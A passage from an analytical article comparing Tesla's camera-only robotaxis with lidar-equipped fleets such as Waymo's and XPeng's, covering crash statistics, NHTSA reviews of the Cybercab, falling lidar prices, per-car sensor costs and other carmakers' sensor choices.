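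The two mileage figures suggest that the robotaxis' crash rate fell after July. They had about nine crashes in perhaps 400,000 miles by the end of July, or more than 20 per million miles, and fifteen over the next 1.6 million miles, or about nine per million. These figures are too rough to prove an improvement. Motorhead argues that the robotaxis have become less safe, because crashes jumped to nine in August and six in September, but that rise doesn't prove a decline in safety because monthly counts don't account for mileage.

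Tesla's robotaxi crash rate may not differ much from Waymo's when all reported crashes are counted. Waymo and Zoox together have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021. If all of them came from Waymo's driverless miles, Waymo's rate would be about 10 per million miles, which is within the interval for Tesla's rate. Waymo's true rate is lower, since some reports came from Zoox or from test drives with a human aboard.

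Injury crashes would be a better basis for comparison, but Tesla's fleet has driven too few miles. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the 24. If there was only one, the 95% confidence interval for Tesla's rate is 0.01 to 2.8 injury crashes per million miles. This interval includes Waymo's rate of 0.67, and its upper limit is just below the 3.25 that Waymo calculates for human drivers in Austin. A second injury crash would raise the upper limit to 3.6 and remove the apparent advantage over human drivers.

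Five of the 43 crashes happened while a remote operator was driving the car. In four of these, the robotaxi had stopped or could not continue on its own. The operator's mistake may have been the immediate cause, but the software had already failed to handle the situation. No Waymo or Zoox report describes a crash while a person was driving remotely. Waymo's remote staff give the car information or advice, and the car continues to drive itself.

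### The Cybercab and NHTSA's audit

Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026. The Cybercab crashed eight times in the first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four of the crashes happened in driverless service, all at about 8 km/h or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with reported injuries happened at higher speeds during tests with a driver. A crash rate can't be calculated because no Cybercab mileage has been published.

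NHTSA opened its audit of the Cybercab on the day the service began, before the car had a crash record. U.S. carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, some of which assume that a car has a brake pedal, a steering wheel and mirrors. The agency is examining the data Tesla relied on and the extent to which Tesla decided that particular standards did not apply.

The audit therefore does not test the Cybercab's cameras, and whether the car meets the standards does not show how well it detects pedestrians. Zoox went through a similar review, which NHTSA closed in 2025 when it granted the company an exemption for its robotaxis.

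ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) reported that Tesla was deploying about 1,000 Cybercabs, which is NHTSA's estimate of how many vehicles the audit covers. The agency said a small number were in service at the start.

In a separate case, NHTSA began reviewing a petition on 9 October about alleged speeding by Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied three videos, and the agency lists no crashes. If the allegation is true, the cameras may have missed a sign, or the software may have read the sign correctly and chosen the wrong speed.

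### Other differences between the fleets

Sensors are one of many differences between Waymo's cars and Tesla's. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. Tesla designs FSD to work without detailed maps, and Tesla owners use it mostly on highways, which Waymo's published comparison excludes. The companies also use different software, remote help and rules for when a car should refuse a trip. Waymo has carried passengers without a driver for years, while Tesla's robotaxis have done so only since January 2026.

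Supervision lowers the crash rate in the dataset on owners' cars, because owners can prevent crashes that the camera-only system would not have avoided. They may fail to do so when they can't see well either, as in the crashes that NHTSA is investigating. Tesla's robotaxis drive without supervision, but only where and when Tesla allows them to.

More driving will make the two robotaxi services easier to compare. If Tesla's true injury crash rate were twice Waymo's, Tesla would need about 12 million driverless miles for a 50% chance of detecting the difference, six times what it had driven by September. Even then, the comparison would be between whole services, so a lower rate for Waymo could be due to lidar, better maps, easier routes or more cautious software.

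## Sensor costs and the choices of other manufacturers

Musk was right in April 2019 that lidar was expensive, but by late 2026 the lidar in an ordinary Chinese car cost about as much as a good tyre.

### Lidar prices from 2010 to 2026

The spinning lidars on the roofs of Google's early test cars came from the Californian company Velodyne and cost about $75,000 each. In January 2017 Waymo said that it had cut the cost by about 90% by building its own, which implies roughly $7,500 each. A year later Velodyne halved the price of its 16-laser model to about $4,000. At that price, a single lidar would still have added about a tenth to the cost of a $40,000 car.

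Prices then fell much further in China. Hesai, the largest Chinese maker, shipped 1,620,406 lidars in 2025 and had revenue of $432.9 million, according to the results republished by Quiver Quantitative (2026). That is at most $267 per lidar, since some of the revenue may have come from other products. In the third quarter of 2026, its lidar business took in 978 million yuan from about 729,700 units (刘, 2026, *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*), an average of 1,340 yuan, or $200 at the exchange rate in Hesai's *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

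RoboSense (2026), its main rival, reported revenue of 672.7 million yuan and sales of about 575,500 lidars for the same quarter, or at most 1,170 yuan ($174) in revenue per lidar. Its unit sales roughly tripled in a year while revenue rose 65%, so revenue per lidar fell by almost half.

These averages include lidars for robots such as lawnmowers, and they fell partly because customers switched to simpler models. Dolphin Research calculated that Hesai's average price dropped 51% in the year to the end of 2025, partly because the ATX had replaced the AT128, which cost several times as much. Hesai had also given its largest customers discounts. The most useful guide for a carmaker is the price of the ATX, which Longport's *HSAI* puts at about 1,000 yuan ($150) for 2026. *HSAI* also reports that lidar is now an option on some cars priced at 80,000 to 100,000 yuan.

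Hesai's lidar business made an operating profit of 145 million yuan that quarter, about 15% of its revenue, which suggests that the low price was not the result of manufacturers selling at a loss to win customers. Manufacturing has also become much cheaper. RoboSense opened a production line in November 2026 that can make 500,000 lidars a year with six people at the final assembly stage.

Laserfair's *Lidar vs. Pure Vision* puts the fall in lidar prices at more than 99.5%. That overstates the saving, because the old rooftop units scanned in every direction, while a typical car lidar today covers only the view ahead. All-round coverage would take three or four modern units, costing perhaps $450 to $800 in total. Even on that basis, the price has fallen by about 99% since the first Google cars.

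Tesla might not get the Chinese price on lidars for cars it sells in the United States. Imports from China face tariffs, and the US Defense Department lists Hesai as a Chinese military company. The listing does not stop a private carmaker from buying Hesai's lidars, but it makes relying on them riskier. A supplier outside China would probably charge more.

### The full bill for one car

Adding a lidar to a car costs more than the price of the sensor, because the car also needs wiring, a mount, a way to keep the sensor clean, factory calibration and enough computing power to process the data.

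Carmakers don't publish what they pay for each part, so any comparison has to use ranges. The table below compares an eight-camera car with the same car plus one forward radar and one forward lidar. The low lidar price is roughly what an ATX costs in China, and the other prices are illustrative assumptions. The electricity figures assume 250,000 kilometres at an average of 50 km/h and a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

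| Cost per car | Cameras only | With one radar and one lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | $160–400 | $160–400 |
| Radar | none | $50–150 |
| Lidar | none | $150–500 |
| Computer | $500–1,500 | $500–1,700 |
| Wiring and mounting | $50–150 | $80–300 |
| Cleaning | $10–50 | $30–150 |
| Calibration | $10–40 | $20–100 |
| Electricity over the car's life | $75–120 | $90–180 |
| Total | $805–2,260 | $1,080–3,480 |

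On these assumptions, using only cameras saves about $275 to $1,220 per car, and the lidar accounts for only about half of that. Tesla delivered about 1.6 million cars in 2025, so it would save about $440 million to $2 billion a year. That total is a good reason for a carmaker to leave out a sensor it considers useless, but the saving per car is a small part of the car's price.

The table excludes the cost of developing the software. If a team working on radar and lidar cost $200 million a year, that would add $125 to each car for a company selling 1.6 million a year, but $2,000 for one selling 100,000. Tesla could therefore afford the extra sensors more easily than most carmakers. Karpathy's objection that they distract engineers from vision is harder to express in dollars, and it applies regardless of the price of lidar.

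Some customers have already paid Tesla for FSD on the promise of unsupervised driving. If Tesla decided that driverless cars needed lidar, these customers could reasonably ask for a refund or an expensive retrofit. This gives the company a financial reason to stay with cameras, regardless of the current price of lidar.

### The cost over a robotaxi's life

A driverless car needs more than one forward lidar. Waymo's sixth-generation system costs less than $20,000 per vehicle, less than half as much as the previous one, according to New Mobility News' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026). If the equivalent equipment for a camera-only robotaxi costs $2,000 to $10,000, a $20,000 system adds $10,000 to $18,000 per vehicle, or $10 billion to $18 billion for a million robotaxis.

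Spread over a robotaxi's working life, the amount looks much smaller:

extra cost per mile = extra cost of equipment / lifetime miles

Sensors cost 2 cents a mile if they are priced at $10,000 and last 500,000 miles, or 9 cents a mile if they are priced at $18,000 and last 200,000 miles. If the car has no passenger for 40% of its miles, the cost is 3 to 15 cents per paid mile, or about 2% to 8% of a fare of $2 a mile. Repairs and cleaning would add to this.

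The sensors are also a small part of Waymo's costs. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $125,000 for the complete vehicle, down from about $200,000 for Waymo's earlier Jaguar I-Pace. The base vehicle reportedly costs $38,000. Adding $20,000 for the driving hardware gives $58,000, less than half of the total. Import duties and installation may explain part of the rest, or the estimates may be inconsistent, but the Ojai would be expensive even without lidar.

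Even a small difference in safety could outweigh the saving on sensors. At Waymo's published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a robotaxi has about 0.2 injury crashes in 300,000 miles. If a camera-only version had twice as many, the sensors would pay for themselves once each extra crash cost the operator $50,000 to $90,000. Claims, repairs and lost service could easily reach that amount, but nobody has shown that leaving out lidar doubles the crash rate.

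### Waymo and the case for fewer, better sensors

In August 2026, Waymo opened the Ojai, an electric van made by the Chinese company Zeekr, to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, 2026). About 300 were in commercial service that month, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

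Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for its sixth-generation Driver. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* gives 29 cameras and 5 lidars for the previous system and reports a 42% reduction in total sensors. Of the 17 sensors Waymo removed, 16 were cameras, so the change was not a move towards Tesla's approach.

Waymo could use fewer cameras because the new ones have 17 megapixels, so each can cover a wider area without losing detail. Waymo (2026) says that they cost no more than ordinary automotive cameras, and that short-range lidars measure distances to within centimetres near pedestrians and opening car doors. The cameras have built-in cleaning systems, and lidar and radar serve as a backup.

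Waymo has also had to pay for more computing. ケータイ Watch's *Waymo、独自設計5nm ASIC搭載の自動運転向け車載コンピューティングシステムを公開* (2026) reports that the company designed its own chip for a computer with more than 1,000 TOPS, at least twice the speed of Tesla's HW4.

Waymo also disagrees with Tesla about how to reach driverless operation. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo called developing driverless cars from driver assistance a "false summit".

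### XPeng's robotaxi without lidar

XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, is the closest parallel to Tesla. It sold cars with lidar for several years but was looking for an alternative by February 2024 (Electrek, 2024). In May 2026 its chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said that cars no longer needed lidar, although it was becoming more common in Chinese models priced above 150,000 yuan, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG's He Xiaopeng*. Liu Xianming, who leads XPeng's AI work, was more cautious and said that whether a car needed lidar depended on its manufacturer's technology.

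XPeng has given several reasons for doing without lidar. According to EVMagz, Liu argued that rain and fog add noise to lidar data, and that seeing very far would require more laser power than safety standards may allow. He also said that older computers could not process enough visual data for a car to drive without lidar, but that newer AI models had changed this. Another XPeng manager said that heavy rain cut lidar's range to less than 30 metres in the company's tests. XPeng has not published the test conditions, and lidar that performs poorly in heavy rain can still be useful on a dry, dark night.

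InsideEVs suggests XPeng had a more practical reason. It had built its new AI system around video, and adding lidar would have meant more data labelling and calibration, and perhaps a redesign. If so, a camera-based system may be the best choice for XPeng even if a company starting afresh would do better with lidar.

XPeng's name for its approach, "pure vision", can be misleading because the P7+, the company's first model designed without lidar, still had radar and ultrasonic sensors. It therefore had more ways to measure distance than a Tesla.

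XPeng has now applied the approach to driverless cars. On 26 October 2026 it announced that it had permission to run a Level 4 demonstration service throughout Guangzhou, a city of more than 18 million people. 郑 (2026), in *小鹏获批广州全域L4级Robotaxi示范运营资质*, reports that the robotaxi uses neither lidar nor high-definition maps. Its four XPeng chips have a combined rating of 3,000 TOPS, about six times HW4's, although companies count TOPS differently. XPeng may therefore be spending part of what it saves on lidar on computing.

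A month later, XPeng was carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, according to *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots* (Monika, 2026). The company planned to begin demonstration operations in selected areas by the end of the year.

### Rivian, Volvo and Mobileye

By contrast, the American electric carmaker Rivian announced in December 2025 that its R2 sport utility vehicle would get a forward lidar from the end of 2026, in addition to 11 cameras and 5 radars. It planned to launch the R2 without the lidar and add it later, together with a new computer. Rivian said that lidar would provide detailed 3D data, back up the other sensors and help in rare situations. Its chief executive, RJ Scaringe, also pointed to the fall in lidar prices. Rivian eventually wants owners to be able to take their eyes off the road, which demands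 more of the sensors than supervised driving does.

Volvo presented the EX90 in 2022 with a roof-mounted lidar from the American company Luminar as standard equipment, and estimated that the lidar could reduce serious accidents by up to 20%. The first cars reached customers before the software could use the lidar for driving, so the estimate was never tested on the road. In 2025 Volvo dropped the lidar and ended the contract, saying that it wanted to limit its supply-chain risk and that Luminar had failed to meet its obligations. Volvo also postponed until at least 2029 its decision on whether to put lidar in its next generation of cars.

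Mobileye uses more types of sensors in systems that require less of the driver. SuperVision, which requires an attentive driver, relies mainly on 11 cameras. Chauffeur adds lidar and high-resolution radar so that drivers can look away from the road in some conditions. Drive is for driverless vehicles, and the version in Volkswagen's ID. Buzz has 13 cameras, 9 lidars and 5 radars. The lidar and radar form the second perception system in Mobileye's argument for redundancy.

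In August 2024 Mobileye closed the unit that was developing its own lidar. It said it did this because its cameras and radar had improved and lidars from other suppliers had become cheaper than it expected. It continued to design driverless systems that use lidar.

### Rules on sensors in China and Europe

Neither China nor Europe requires lidar by name. China's industry ministry published a draft safety standard for Level 2 systems in September 2025, with a planned start in 2027. The draft specifies situations that a car must handle and how it must monitor the driver, but leaves the choice of sensors to the manufacturer. Guangzhou has also approved driverless trials of XPeng's robotaxi, which does not use lidar.

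European countries apply United Nations regulations that work similarly. Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, and Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping. Under Regulation 157, a system that drives at up to 60 km/h must have a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. A car that reacts in one second and slows by 5 metres per second every second needs about 44 metres to stop from that speed. Manufacturers can meet this requirement with any sensor, but the system must also recognise when bad weather shortens its range.

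The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles likewise require manufacturers to demonstrate safety within the conditions they choose.

Such rules can still favour one kind of sensor in practice. If a regulator required a car to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing 100 metres away on an unlit road, many manufacturers might find it easier to add lidar than to improve their cameras. If the rule allowed it, a camera-only car could instead comply by driving more slowly.

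### What a company's choice can prove

Carmakers are buying more lidar because they expect to gain from it, though not necessarily in safety. A visible lidar on the roof can help sell a car in China, where buyers compare equipment lists. A carmaker may also want lidar so that it can later offer Level 3 driving. The manufacturer can become liable for crashes while a Level 3 system is in control, which gives it a strong incentive to buy a backup sensor even if the benefit is uncertain.

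Luminar filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, a month after Volvo ended their contract. Luminar had large debts and had built capacity for orders that Volvo then cut heavily. In the same quarter, Hesai shipped 631,000 lidars, almost three times as many as a year earlier. Luminar's failure is therefore evidence about its costs and its dependence on one customer, but very weak evidence about whether lidar works. In March 2025, a car with Luminar's lidar had passed the three Mark Rober tests that the Tesla failed.

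Manufacturers' sensor choices for supervised cars are also weak evidence about which sensors driverless cars need. Mobileye can sell a system based mainly on cameras to one customer and a system with nine lidars to another without contradiction, because a human driver is responsible for noticing the first system's mistakes. Tesla's decision to use the same kind of sensors for both supervised and driverless cars is more unusual.

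XPeng's robotaxi makes Tesla's decision to rely on cameras look less isolated, but its record is still very short. It had completed just over 2,000 test rides by late October. At 10 kilometres each, that is about 20,000 kilometres, which an average human driver would probably cover without a crash.
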